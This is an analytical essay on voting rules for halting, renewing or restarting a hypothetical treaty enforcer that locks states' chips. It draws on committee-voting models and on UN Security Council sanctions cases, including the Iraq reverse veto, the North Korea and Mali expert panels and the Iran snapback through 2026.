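The jury models give every juror the same goal, but Northland and its three allies will vote to stop even a sound enforcer, whatever the evidence. This can make the other eleven states vote more honestly. Under a ten-vote rule, an honest government that expects those four votes to stop will see that its own vote is decisive only when the other ten honest states split five to five. Their evidence then cancels out, so the government should follow its own. In effect, the eleven honest states decide by simple majority.

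Westland's case is harder because five governments refuse to stop the enforcer whatever the evidence, so all ten others must agree, like a unanimous jury. If each votes on its own evidence, which is right 70% of the time, they fail to stop a faulty enforcer 97% of the time. If they reason strategically, that falls to 48%, but they also stop a sound enforcer 20% of the time. The same threshold therefore produces different behaviour depending on who brings the complaint.

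Governments can also be bribed. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) showed that an outsider can control a committee's vote at no cost by promising each member a reward payable only if that member's vote is decisive. Each member then does best to vote as asked, and since nearly all of them do, no single vote is decisive and the briber owes nothing. If Northland offered cheap gas on those terms, it might pay nobody under a ten-vote rule, but under unanimity every vote is decisive, so it would owe all fourteen.

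*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* finds a similar pattern in the methods of Jimmy Hoffa, an American union leader who tried to convince jurors that he had already bribed the rest. Bribing more members than necessary makes each vote less likely to decide the outcome, so each member accepts a smaller bribe. The reactor arithmetic treated the number of Northland's allies as fixed, but Northland could buy some, and a few extra votes may cost it little. Such offers work best when the briber can see how each member voted, so a secret ballot would make them less effective. A shutdown order signed by ten governments would show Northland who had voted for it.

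Favours can replace bribes when the same governments vote repeatedly. *A Model of Repeated Collective Decisions* (Macé and Treibich, 2023) describes a committee whose members may support one another across decisions without an explicit deal, a kind of silent logrolling. The threshold has no simple effect on this trading, so raising it does not reliably make the trading harder.

### A high threshold as a promise to oneself

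A group may also want a high threshold because it expects its own resolve to weaken. A government that promises stable prices, for example, will later be tempted to create money for a short boom, and people who foresee this will not believe the promise. The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. *Committees with supermajority voting yield commitment with flexibility* (Dal Bó, 2006) showed that a large committee of randomly chosen members can serve the same purpose if it votes after seeing what shock has hit the economy and needs the right supermajority. The rule in effect gives the decision to a member more cautious than the median one, but a large enough shock will persuade that member too.

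Suppose that, when the fifteen states sign the treaty, the middle state wants to stop the enforcer only if a suspected fault is costing more than $10 billion a month. Once penalties start to hurt, the states become less patient. The least patient state would now stop the enforcer at $1 billion a month, the next at $2 billion, and so on up to $15 billion. An eight-vote rule would stop it at $8 billion, earlier than the states had intended. A ten-vote rule restores the original $10 billion threshold, and all fifteen states would still vote to stop the enforcer over a fault costing $20 billion.

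Dal Bó found that the best threshold rises with the strength of the temptation. In the example, if the middle state had originally wanted $12 billion, the treaty would need twelve votes. The best threshold is also higher when members are more alike. If the states' limits were only half a billion apart, centred on the same $8 billion, restoring $10 billion would again take twelve votes. The best threshold is lower in a volatile economy, where the group needs to change course more often. By that logic, a new enforcer with unknown faults should have a lower threshold than one with a long clean record. When there is no temptation, Dal Bó's committee chooses a simple majority, which might suit routine questions such as when to replace worn meters.

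Dal Bó's argument fits an enforcer imperfectly. The members in Dal Bó's model share a temptation, while the temptation to stop an enforcer falls mostly on the accused state and its friends, and a rival may be tempted to leave Westland's chips locked. Requiring a supermajority to stop the enforcer restrains the first temptation but makes it easier to act on the second. A supermajority rule also commits a group only to the status quo. *Supermajority Voting Rules* (2002), an earlier version of Dal Bó's argument, makes this explicit. If the enforcer stops by default, requiring a supermajority to continue commits the states to stopping it.

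Votes to suspend budget rules are a closer parallel. Japan's Public Finance Act forbids the government from borrowing to cover a deficit, but parliament can lift the ban with a special law that needs only a simple majority. Arawatari and Ono (2026) report in *Optimal Supermajority Threshold for Suspending Fiscal Rules* that governments have passed such laws so often that the ban no longer works in practice. A stable bloc of eight states could likewise suspend an enforcer so often that it no longer works in practice.

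In Arawatari and Ono's model, the best threshold for suspending a spending limit lies above one half and below unanimity. It is higher when the limit is looser, and it does not depend on how much debt the country has. It falls as the parties' preferences move apart, which is consistent with Dal Bó's conclusion that divided groups need lower thresholds. The result depends on the assumption that a government with broader support deserves more freedom. That makes sense for an elected majority, but votes that Northland has obtained with gas contracts are not evidence that the enforcer is faulty.

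A high threshold can also make voters hastier. Messner and Polborn (2008), in *The option to wait in collective decisions*, studied irreversible decisions that a group can take now or postpone until it knows more. Under a supermajority rule, some voters may become less cautious in the first round because a proposal they might want later could fail. States that doubted they could assemble ten votes again might scrap an enforcer on the first bad report. A reversible pause would give them less reason to hurry.

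### Votes that nobody can enforce

A vote among governments settles something only if the losers accept it. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, which appeared as a journal article in 2006, asked which rules survive when nobody can make them. In their model, a joint project benefits each member by B, but only if all of them take part. Taking part costs a supporter less than B and an opponent more. If someone could enforce the result, the ideal number of votes out of N would be

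q* = N × (opponent's cost − B) / (opponent's cost − supporter's cost), rounded up

Suppose each of fifteen states receives a benefit of 1, and the cost is 0.5 for each supporter and 2 for each opponent. Each supporter then gains 0.5 and each opponent loses 1. The gains of ten supporters exactly offset the losses of five opponents, so the ideal threshold is two thirds.

Without enforcement, an outvoted state saves 1 by refusing to take part, though its refusal ends cooperation for good. It complies only if

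1 ≤ U × δ / (1 − δ)

where U is its average gain per decision and δ is the weight it gives the next decision relative to the present one. If each state independently favours each project 80% of the time, U is 0.21 under the ten-vote rule, and δ must be at least 0.83. Less patient governments would defect, and raising the threshold to twelve would not help, because an outvoted state would still save 1 by refusing. Only unanimity removes the problem, since nobody is ever outvoted. The best rule is therefore either ten votes or fifteen, with nothing in between. Unanimity is costly, however. All fifteen states agree only 3.5% of the time, and the average gain falls to about a twelfth of what the ten-vote rule would yield.

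Maggi and Morelli expect majority rule where governments last longer, decide more often, have similar preferences or can compensate the losers. For some levels of patience, the best arrangement is unanimity on sensitive matters and majority rule on technical ones, which is similar to the European Union's practice. Their finding on similar preferences seems to conflict with Dal Bó's, but Dal Bó assumes the losers will obey and asks how high the threshold should be, while Maggi and Morelli ask whether the losers will obey.

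In the model, doing nothing requires no cooperation, so unanimity is safe. Keeping an enforcer running does require cooperation, because a state that wants it stopped can leave the treaty, remove the meters or buy chips without locks. For impatient governments, the self-enforcing rule would therefore be unanimity to continue, which suits Northland perfectly because any single state could end enforcement. A ten-vote rule for stopping is workable only if the chips put defectors at a serious disadvantage, for instance because a state that leaves the treaty cannot unlock the chips it already has.

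## The Security Council veto: sanctions that one state could keep or end

The jury models gave every member an equal vote, but on the United Nations (UN) Security Council, five of the fifteen members can each block a decision alone. The Council can impose sanctions that every UN member must carry out, so it is one of the closest counterparts to a body that controls an enforcer. Some sanctions continue until the Council votes to end them, so a single veto can keep them in force. Others expire unless the Council votes to renew them, so a single veto can end them.

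*Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) sets out the voting rule in Article 27 of the UN Charter. A decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", who are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In practice a permanent member can abstain without vetoing a decision, although the text, read literally, requires all five to vote yes. Sanctions on Libya passed in 1992 with ten votes in favour and five abstentions, including China's. A proposal therefore fails if any seven members do not vote for it, or if one permanent member votes against it.

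*Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, a nonprofit that follows the Council, describes the veto's origins. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any council member could block action, and gridlock followed. The UN's founders kept that power only for the strongest states, which would not have joined without it. When smaller states objected in 1945, US senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have torn up the Charter. He then tore up a copy of the draft.

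### Iraq: sanctions with no end date

The Council imposed sweeping sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. It lifted most of them only in May 2003, after a US-led invasion had overthrown Saddam Hussein. The sanctions had no end date, so ending them required a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. The law professor David Caron called this power a "reverse veto".

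The conditions for lifting the sanctions were also vague. MERIP (1995), a research group on the Middle East, notes that Iraq had to comply with "all other relevant resolutions", which some members took to include one on how Iraq treated its own people. Each permanent member could therefore decide for itself whether Iraq had done enough. US President George Bush and British Prime Minister John Major said more than once that the sanctions must stay until Hussein fell, although no resolution required this. Their governments softened this position in 1993, but Galbraith reports that the American reverse veto still prevented any easing.

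By 2001, international support for the sanctions and compliance with them were both falling. MERIP's *Smart Sanctions* (2001) describes an American and British plan to let in more civilian goods while tightening other controls. Russia objected, and the Council seemed unlikely to meet its early July deadline for agreement. Any one permanent member could stop the Council from ending the sanctions or redesigning them.

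Vetoes can make an attempted halt much more likely to fail. Suppose that an enforcer under the Council's rules develops a fault, and that each of the fifteen states independently has an 80% chance of being willing to stop it. Without vetoes, the required nine states would be willing 98% of the time. If five states hold vetoes and use them whenever they are unwilling, the motion passes only 33% of the time, because all five must agree (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

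States that cannot end sanctions by a vote can stop obeying them. In December 1979 Britain told the Council that it had ended its sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, nine days before the Council called on all states to end theirs. Britain took the opposite position on Iraq in 1991, when its ambassador insisted that only the Council could judge when the sanctions should end. A chip-locking enforcer would remove most of this option, because it could keep Westland's chips locked without the cooperation of Westland's trading partners.

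States can also use old mandates for new purposes. The reverse veto protected the Council's resolutions on the first Gulf War from repeal, and Galbraith notes that the United States later cited them as legal grounds for the second.

### North Korea: permanent sanctions, expiring monitors

The Council's sanctions on North Korea are also open-ended, but the mandate of the panel of experts that investigated violations had to be renewed every year. The Council renewed it unanimously for fourteen years, until Russia vetoed the renewal on 28 March 2024. The panel closed at the end of April.

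According to the UN's summary of the meeting, *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*, Russia called the sanctions "detached from reality" and the panel biased. The United States replied that the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations, and South Korea compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". The accusation that Russia wanted to hide its violations is plausible, since several members had just accused it of buying North Korean munitions for its war in Ukraine. But Russia also wanted a one-year limit on the entire sanctions regime, which it had made a condition of renewing the panel.

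That demand shows how an expiry date lets a veto holder seek concessions in return for renewal. Malta's delegate said the draft already contained significant concessions, including a promise to keep the panel's midterm report confidential. Galbraith had observed nine years earlier that bodies with expiring mandates have a reason to attend closely to each permanent member's concerns. The North Korea panel reported on a permanent member anyway and lost its mandate. If the fifteen states had to renew their enforcer every year, its operators would have the same reason to be lenient with any state that held a veto.

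A small risk of a veto adds up over repeated renewals. If each of the five permanent members had an independent 2% chance each year of vetoing the panel's renewal, the panel would have a 24% chance of surviving fourteen annual renewals. Without vetoes, seven Council members would have to withhold their support to end it.

China or Russia can veto any draft that would tighten the sanctions on North Korea, as both did in May 2022. The United States, Britain or France can veto any draft that would loosen them, and Russia can prevent the return of the monitors. The sanctions remain in force, and the committee that manages them still works. On 13 November 2026 it amended an entry on its blacklist, according to a UN notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

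After the veto, the United States began to look for another way to monitor the sanctions (Davenport, 2024, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*). The result was the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), formed in October 2024 according to its members' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026). Its eleven members include the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia. A Security Council veto cannot close the team because it is not a UN body.

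The team still produces evidence, including MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), which covers North Korean workers abroad and draws on members' own information and public sources. The team warned 35 countries before naming them in the report. In late October 2026, eleven countries and the European Union cited the team's findings and welcomed new American, Australian and European sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

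However, the team lacks the panel's UN mandate, and all its members are on one side of the dispute. North Korea dismisses it as a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports that a human rights group in Seoul found that North Korea's banned coal exports had rebounded in the absence of UN oversight. It is hard to say how much of the rebound is due to the panel's closure, since the trade runs through China and Russia, which might have tolerated it even with the panel in place.

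### Mali: the same veto, with a better excuse

In Mali, the sanctions themselves had an expiry date. The Council imposed them in 2017, at the Malian government's request, against people who obstructed a 2015 peace agreement. By 2023 they consisted of a travel ban and asset freeze on eight people, whom Human Rights Watch's *Russian Veto Puts Rights in Mali at Risk* (2023) describes as suspected of sabotaging the agreement. On 30 August 2023, a day before the sanctions were due to expire, Russia vetoed their renewal.

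The UN's summary of that meeting, *Veto by Russian Federation Results in Security Council's Failure*, records a second vote, on Russia's offer to extend the sanctions for one final year if the Council dissolved the panel that monitored them. Almost no members supported the offer.

| Date | Draft | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2023 | Renew Mali sanctions and panel | 13 | 1 (Russia) | 1 (China) | Vetoed; sanctions and panel ended |
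| 30 August 2023 | Renew Mali sanctions, dissolve panel | 1 (Russia) | 1 (Japan) | 13 | Too few votes |
| 28 March 2024 | Renew North Korea panel | 13 | 1 (Russia) | 1 (China) | Vetoed; panel ended |

Much as in the North Korean case, one permanent member ended a measure that thirteen members wanted to keep, soon after the monitors had reported something embarrassing. That month, the Mali panel had accused Malian troops and their foreign partners, believed to be the Russian mercenary group Wagner, of grave abuses, according to The New Arab's *UN sanctions in Mali to end after Russia vetoes renewal*. Russia was willing to keep the sanctions without the panel, which also suggests that its objection was to the panel.

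But Russia had a better argument here, since Mali itself had asked the Council to lift the sanctions. Mali did so because its reasons for originally requesting them no longer applied and because it considered the panel biased (Magliveras, 2023). The three African members of the Council considered Mali's request but still voted to continue the sanctions. A target's request to end a penalty is weak evidence that the penalty is wrong, and Northland would make the same request.

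The other members could also have kept the travel ban and asset freeze for another year by passing Russia's draft, which needed nine votes, but thirteen of them abstained.

### Caron's proposal

In 1993, Caron proposed a way around the reverse veto. The Council could include in a resolution a special voting rule for ending that resolution, so that a supermajority would be enough and no permanent member could block the decision. This would give the ten elected members more influence and would not require amending the Charter.

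The permanent members would first have to accept the rule. A state that badly wants sanctions may value its reverse veto and can refuse any text that removes it. On military force, Galbraith adds that the United States might prefer to act without a resolution rather than accept one that others could easily cancel. It might still agree to a high threshold, expecting that the others would never reach it. Galbraith thinks the Council can lawfully delegate the power to end a resolution if there is enough protection against arbitrary use. A supermajority requirement seems to offer that protection.

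Choosing the number of votes required is harder, because it involves the same trade-off between wrongful and failed halts as setting an enforcer's threshold. In June 1993 only six members voted to lift the arms embargo on Bosnia, three short of the nine required, so the resolution failed without a veto. A state that opposed lifting sanctions and was outvoted could also keep its own sanctions in place.

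Since the 1990s the Council has relied more on expiry dates, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let a single state bring sanctions back. Caron's rule covers votes to end a measure, not votes to renew one, so it would not have kept the monitoring panels for Mali and North Korea in place. A nine-vote rule for renewals would have, since each panel's renewal received thirteen votes. A related proposal, *Inspections and Their Enforcement*, would let permanent members veto an inspection regime only while the Council is designing it. After that, any nine votes could trigger enforcement.

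### Why the accused can vote

The Charter's recusal rule, Article 27(3), requires a Council member that is a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on decisions under Chapter VI, which deals with peaceful settlement, and on certain decisions about regional arrangements. The rule does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII, which covers coercive measures such as sanctions and military force.

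The UN's founders left this gap deliberately. They had disagreed about whether a state should be able to vote against action over its own conduct, as Italy had done in the League of Nations. At Yalta in February 1945, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a compromise. A great power would have to abstain when the Council tried to mediate its dispute, but it could still veto measures against itself. The founders also thought the major powers should be able to block enforcement that might involve their own armed forces. As a result, Russia had no duty to abstain from the vote on the North Korea panel, even if the panel had caught it breaking the sanctions.

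Members have mostly ignored even this limited rule. Security Council Report counts eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, and cites a scholar who found sixteen violations between 1952 and 1990. Since 1960, recusal has been extremely rare. The Charter does not define a "dispute" or a "party" to one, and resolutions often do not specify which chapter they fall under. Sponsors could label their drafts as Chapter VI, or the General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, but neither step would extend the rule to sanctions.

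Recusal would also let allies of the accused state vote. North Korea and Mali had no seats on the Council. A broader rule might have excluded Russia from voting on North Korea because the panel had reported on Russia too, but it would not have done so if the panel had found violations only by North Korea.

### Current practice and reform

Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes from the UN's founding to the end of 2025, of which the Soviet Union and Russia cast 155 and the United States 94. Use of the veto has risen, with permanent members casting 47 between 2015 and 2024, compared with 36 in the previous 25 years. In 2024 they blocked seven drafts, the most since 1986. France and Britain have not used the veto since December 1989. These counts leave out drafts that sponsors dropped or weakened because a permanent member threatened a veto.

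Most reform efforts try to make vetoes embarrassing. France and Mexico have asked permanent members not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states support them, but France is the only permanent member among those states. A separate code of conduct has 130 supporters, including France and Britain. Since April 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, and every permanent member that cast one has chosen to speak there. According to Security Council Report, this has improved transparency but has not curtailed the veto.

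Abolishing the veto would require amending the UN Charter, which needs ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Any of the five can therefore block the change. If an enforcer's treaty had the same amendment rule, a veto granted to win a powerful state's signature would probably be permanent.

### Vetoes over an enforcer

Suppose five of the fifteen treaty states hold vetoes, and one of them is Southland, an ally of Northland and a rival of Westland. If the enforcer runs until the states vote to stop it, Southland cannot free Northland on its own, but it can keep a faulty enforcer locking Westland's chips even if the other fourteen states want it stopped. If the enforcer stops unless the states renew it every year, Southland can free Northland by vetoing the renewal. Westland is better off under the second rule because any veto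 holder can end the faulty enforcement, though Westland may have to wait months for the next renewal.

A Council veto protects its holder and the holder's allies under either default, because new penalties also need a vote. Russia vetoed resolutions on its invasion of Ukraine, and the United States has most often used its veto to block decisions it considers harmful to Israel. An enforcer that applies penalties automatically would remove this protection. If Southland broke the cap under the first default, its veto could not unlock its own chips. A state in Southland's position would probably see this before signing and ask for a vote before each penalty, an expiring mandate or a veto over changes to the enforcer's rules. A vote before each penalty would let Southland block any penalty on itself or its allies, and an expiring mandate would let it end their penalties at the next renewal.

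The treaty should also give all of an enforcer's parts the same default, which the Council did not do for North Korea. If the locks were permanent but the authority to read the meters needed renewal, Southland could shut off the meters by blocking renewal. The enforcer could no longer detect new breaches, and a state whose chips were already locked would have no readings to show it had stopped breaking the cap.

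## The Iran nuclear deal's snapback: one state can trigger, and a veto cannot stop it

A voting rule can also let a veto restore sanctions. In 2015 Iran was negotiating limits on its nuclear programme with six powers. The United States and its European allies wanted to be able to restore the UN's sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed new ones. Under the negotiators' solution, which diplomats call the snapback, the Security Council votes after a complaint on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. If that vote fails, even because of a single veto, the sanctions return.

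### How the clause works

On 14 July 2015, Iran agreed the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The Security Council endorsed it six days later in Resolution 2231 (full text in United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). The old sanctions would end once the IAEA, which inspects nuclear programmes, confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed first steps.

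Under the snapback clause, any participant state may notify the Council of an issue that the state "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal. The Council then has thirty days to vote on a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must submit one. Unless the Council adopts the draft, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

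A permanent member that gives notice can also veto the draft that would continue sanctions relief, and the other fourteen Council members cannot override the veto. President Obama told Americans in 2015 that "America can trigger snapback on our own." Germany can also give notice but has no veto, so it would need a permanent member to vote against the draft or seven Council members to withhold their support. The European Union cannot give notice because only states have that right under the resolution. Iran theoretically could, but this would only bring sanctions on itself.

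The notifying state can call off the process within the thirty days if the participants resolve the issue. Restored sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts that companies signed with Iran during the sanctions relief, as long as those contracts complied with the deal. The resolution also notes Iran's warning that it would treat a snapback as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments, so using the clause would probably end the deal. Unless a snapback happened first, Resolution 2231 would lapse on 18 October 2025, and the clause with it. The old sanctions would then end permanently, and the Council would stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue.

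The resolution used a second reverse vote to help Iran. When the deal's joint commission recommended letting a state sell Iran nuclear equipment, the recommendation took effect unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days, and any permanent member could veto that resolution.

### Who may trigger, by what standard, after what delay

Galbraith calls such a clause a trigger termination because it lets someone other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. Each one has an activator, a standard the activator must apply, and a delay before the change takes effect. In Resolution 2231, the activator is any participant state, the standard is that state's belief that there has been significant non-performance, and the delay is 30 days. The deal adds a dispute procedure of up to 35 days before the notice, so completing both steps takes up to about 65 days.

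The few earlier clauses of this kind relied on the UN secretary-general. In 1995 the Council provided that certain sanctions on the former Yugoslavia would end a fixed time after the secretary-general reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace accords. In 1999 it provided that some sanctions on the Taliban would end once the secretary-general reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden. In both cases an official with little stake in the result had to report a fact that others could check.

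Galbraith argues that the more likely an activator is to act arbitrarily, the stricter the standard for activation should be. Under the Iran clause, the activator is risky because it is a single state, and the standard is loose because that state needs only to believe that a serious breach has occurred. Galbraith considers the clause lawful, "though with little room to spare", because the state must hold that belief in good faith. If it plainly does not, other states can treat the trigger as invalid and decline to restore the sanctions.

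The low threshold helped secure the deal, and Galbraith thinks it was justified in this case. A single-state trigger is also fairer than the reverse veto that kept sanctions on Iraq, since a state using a reverse veto has no standard to meet. But Galbraith recommends that most future clauses require agreement from more than one state, such as two permanent members or a majority of the Council. Caron's supermajority would be a higher threshold still. The three parts can also offset one another. A secretary-general with wide discretion and a one-week delay might act about as readily as two permanent members who must make a specific finding and then wait two months, and other states might find the secretary-general's version more legitimate.

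Requiring notice from a second state can greatly reduce the risk of a groundless snapback. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six states other than Iran has a 2% chance a year of giving notice without good grounds. The chance of at least one such notice over ten years is 1 − 0.98^60, or 70%. If two states had to give notice in the same year, the risk would fall to about 5.5%. Both figures assume that the states decide independently, which allies usually don't do.

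### 2020: a notice that most of the Council ignored

The United States made the first attempt to trigger snapback, although it had withdrawn from the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions on Iran. On 14 August 2020 it asked the Council to extend an arms embargo that was due to expire that October, and only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Six days later it gave notice under the snapback clause.

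The United States based its case on the wording of the resolution, which names it as a participant in the deal and has no provision for removing a participant that leaves. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members opposed its attempt to trigger snapback, most of them because they thought a state that had quit the deal was no longer a participant. The Council's president took no action on the notice, and the Council never voted on a draft to continue the sanctions relief.

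Under the clause, not voting on the draft has the same effect as rejecting it, so in September 2020 the United States announced that the sanctions had returned. Nearly everyone else held that the US notice was invalid and the sanctions had not returned, and other governments went on as before. The next US administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

Galbraith foresaw that states might refuse to recognize a snapback triggered in bad faith. The 2020 dispute was instead about who could trigger it, which a clearer one-sentence definition would have settled.

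### 2025: the sanctions return

On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice together. They said Iran had stopped keeping its commitments in 2019 and had since exceeded every limit in the deal. China replied that the American withdrawal had deprived Iran of the deal's economic benefits and left it no choice but to scale back its compliance. Iran denied breaching the deal. The clause does not distinguish between a state that breaks the deal and one that stops keeping it after another party has withdrawn.

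The thirty days also served as a bargaining period. The three governments offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. On 9 September Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo that covered all of Iran's nuclear facilities, and Russia regarded the agreement as serious progress. France's delegate said Iran still would not disclose the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium.

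South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the draft required by the resolution. The Council voted on it on 19 September and did not adopt it (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). Russia and China then proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months to allow more time for talks. That draft failed on 26 September (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*).

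| Date | Draft | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keep the sanctions lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend Resolution 2231 to 18 April 2026 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for both drafts, and Guyana and South Korea abstained both times. Neither draft came near nine votes, so the three Western permanent members did not need their vetoes. The outcome still depended on the Council voting on whether to continue relief rather than whether to impose sanctions. If all nine members that voted against relief had supported a new sanctions resolution, it would have had exactly the nine votes required, but Russia or China could have vetoed it. Some of the nine might not have supported new sanctions. Slovenia, for example, described its vote as a message that the deal needed a reset.

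The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on the night of 27 September, three weeks before the clause was due to expire. A notice given after the middle of September would have come too late. An expiring trigger therefore pressures its holders to use it, even when a few more months of talks might do more good.

Russia and China rejected the result. Russia's ambassador argued that the three governments had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and broken their own obligations under it, as Mishra reported in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. The British ambassador answered that the resolution required only a notice from a participant that believed there had been significant non-performance. Paragraph 11 of the resolution supports the British reading because it doesn't mention completing the dispute procedure first. The negotiators did not reconcile this with the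 deal, which does include that step, and each side relied on the document that supported its position.

Russia's delegate told the Council on 26 September 2025, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." On this view, Resolution 2231 lapsed on 18 October, ending the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue. Western states hold that it did not lapse, because the resolution cancels its own expiry if a snapback comes first. Both positions are internally consistent and differ only on whether the snapback notice was valid, which the resolution gave nobody the authority to decide.

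Either of two changes to the rule would have distinguished the American attempt of 2020 from the European one of 2025. If the clause had required notices from two or three participants, the American attempt would have failed and the European one would have succeeded. If the vote to keep relief had needed nine votes but allowed no veto, the thirteen members that opposed the American attempt could have cancelled it. The European attempt would still have succeeded, because only four members voted to keep relief in 2025. But neither change would have satisfied Russia and China, which objected in 2025 even though three states had given notice and nine members had voted against keeping relief.

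### 2026: sanctions without a working committee

The snapback also formally revived the Iran sanctions committee and its panel of experts. Before the September vote, some analysts warned that Russia and China could obstruct the committee, its chair and the panel (Security Council Report, 2025). Within a year, the two countries had obstructed all three.

The committee adopts its reports by consensus, so any member can stop one. In March 2026 the United States, then president of the Council, scheduled a briefing on the committee's work. China and Russia blocked the Council's programme for the month and the committee's draft report. The United States held the meeting anyway, after winning a procedural vote on the agenda, which cannot be vetoed. In April, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), China and Russia opposed an American request to update the sanctions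 list and rejected the experts the UN had proposed for the panel.

| Step | Consent it needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the sanctions | Notice from one participant, and no resolution to keep relief | Restored in September 2025; Russia and China dispute it |
| Put Iran on the agenda | Nine votes, no veto | Passed 11–2, with two abstentions, in March and June 2026 |
| Adopt a committee report | Every member | Blocked in March 2026 |
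| Update the list and appoint experts | No objection | Blocked in April 2026 |
| Choose a committee chair | Every member | No agreement by mid-September 2026 |
| Renew the panel | Nine votes, no veto | Vetoed in September 2026 |

The dispute over the chair spread to committees that had nothing to do with Iran. Council members negotiate the year's chairs as a package, so no committee gets a chair until they agree on all of them. Russia and China would not accept a package that included the Iran committee, and the Western members insisted on including it. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) calls this the longest period without chairs since 1979, when the Council first recorded its decision on chairs in a presidential note. By 19 August it had lasted nearly eight months, a record according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month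 deadlock* (Massoud, 2026).

Each month's Council president stood in for the missing chairs but did only the most urgent work. Sanctions committees could not hear from UN agencies, and a working group on children in armed conflict, already behind the year before, had seven unfinished reports. Some members apparently did not want the substitutes to do more, since normal operations would have reduced the pressure for a settlement. Presidents could also decline tasks they disagreed with. China would not circulate the Iran committee's report during its presidency in May, so Colombia circulated it in June.

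Colombia also tried to broker a compromise. The members would agree informally on a chair for the Iran committee, the committee would meet to appoint that person, and the Council would then publish a list of all the other chairs. France, Britain and the United States accepted, although they had strongly opposed separating the Iran committee from the rest. Russia and China objected because the plan involved a meeting of a committee that, in their view, did not exist.

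In early September the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaking its nuclear obligations (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). Russia and China did not change their position, and on 17 September they vetoed a one-year renewal of the expert panel. Eleven Council members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The panel had no members in its year of existence because the Council never approved the candidates (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026).

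The United States said that Russia and China cast the vetoes to suppress reporting on their own dealings with Iran. That motive is plausible and fits the North Korean case, but the two countries would probably have voted the same way without it. They had objected to every step that treated the snapback as valid, including the wording of an agenda, and this panel had not yet accused anybody.

The committee survives because, unlike the panel, it has no fixed term (The Citizen, *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*). After the veto, the American delegation said it would give up on the panel and concentrate on appointing a chair and updating the sanctions list (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). By 1 October it was also seeking a separate multinational body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud 2026, *US pushes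 for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). That body will probably be modelled on the team that eleven countries set up for North Korea.

Britain told the General Assembly that the sanctions still bound every UN member (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026)). The sanctions freeze Iranian assets and ban arms deals, and governments that accept them can enforce them without a committee. China and Russia do not consider themselves bound.

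It is hard to tell whether the snapback has changed Iran's behaviour. UN inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, before the snapback notice. A larger war began in February 2026. The case is better evidence about procedure. One notice was enough to restore the sanctions, but administering them required the consent of Russia and China, which denied that the sanctions were back in force.

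### Restarting an enforcer, and stopping one

The snapback restarted enforcement, so its closest equivalent in the fifteen-state treaty would be a rule for restarting the enforcer after a halt. If restarting the enforcer takes ten votes, Northland and five allies can keep it off. Under a snapback rule, any state could give notice, and the enforcer would resume after a week unless ten states voted to keep it off. Northland would then need nine allies.

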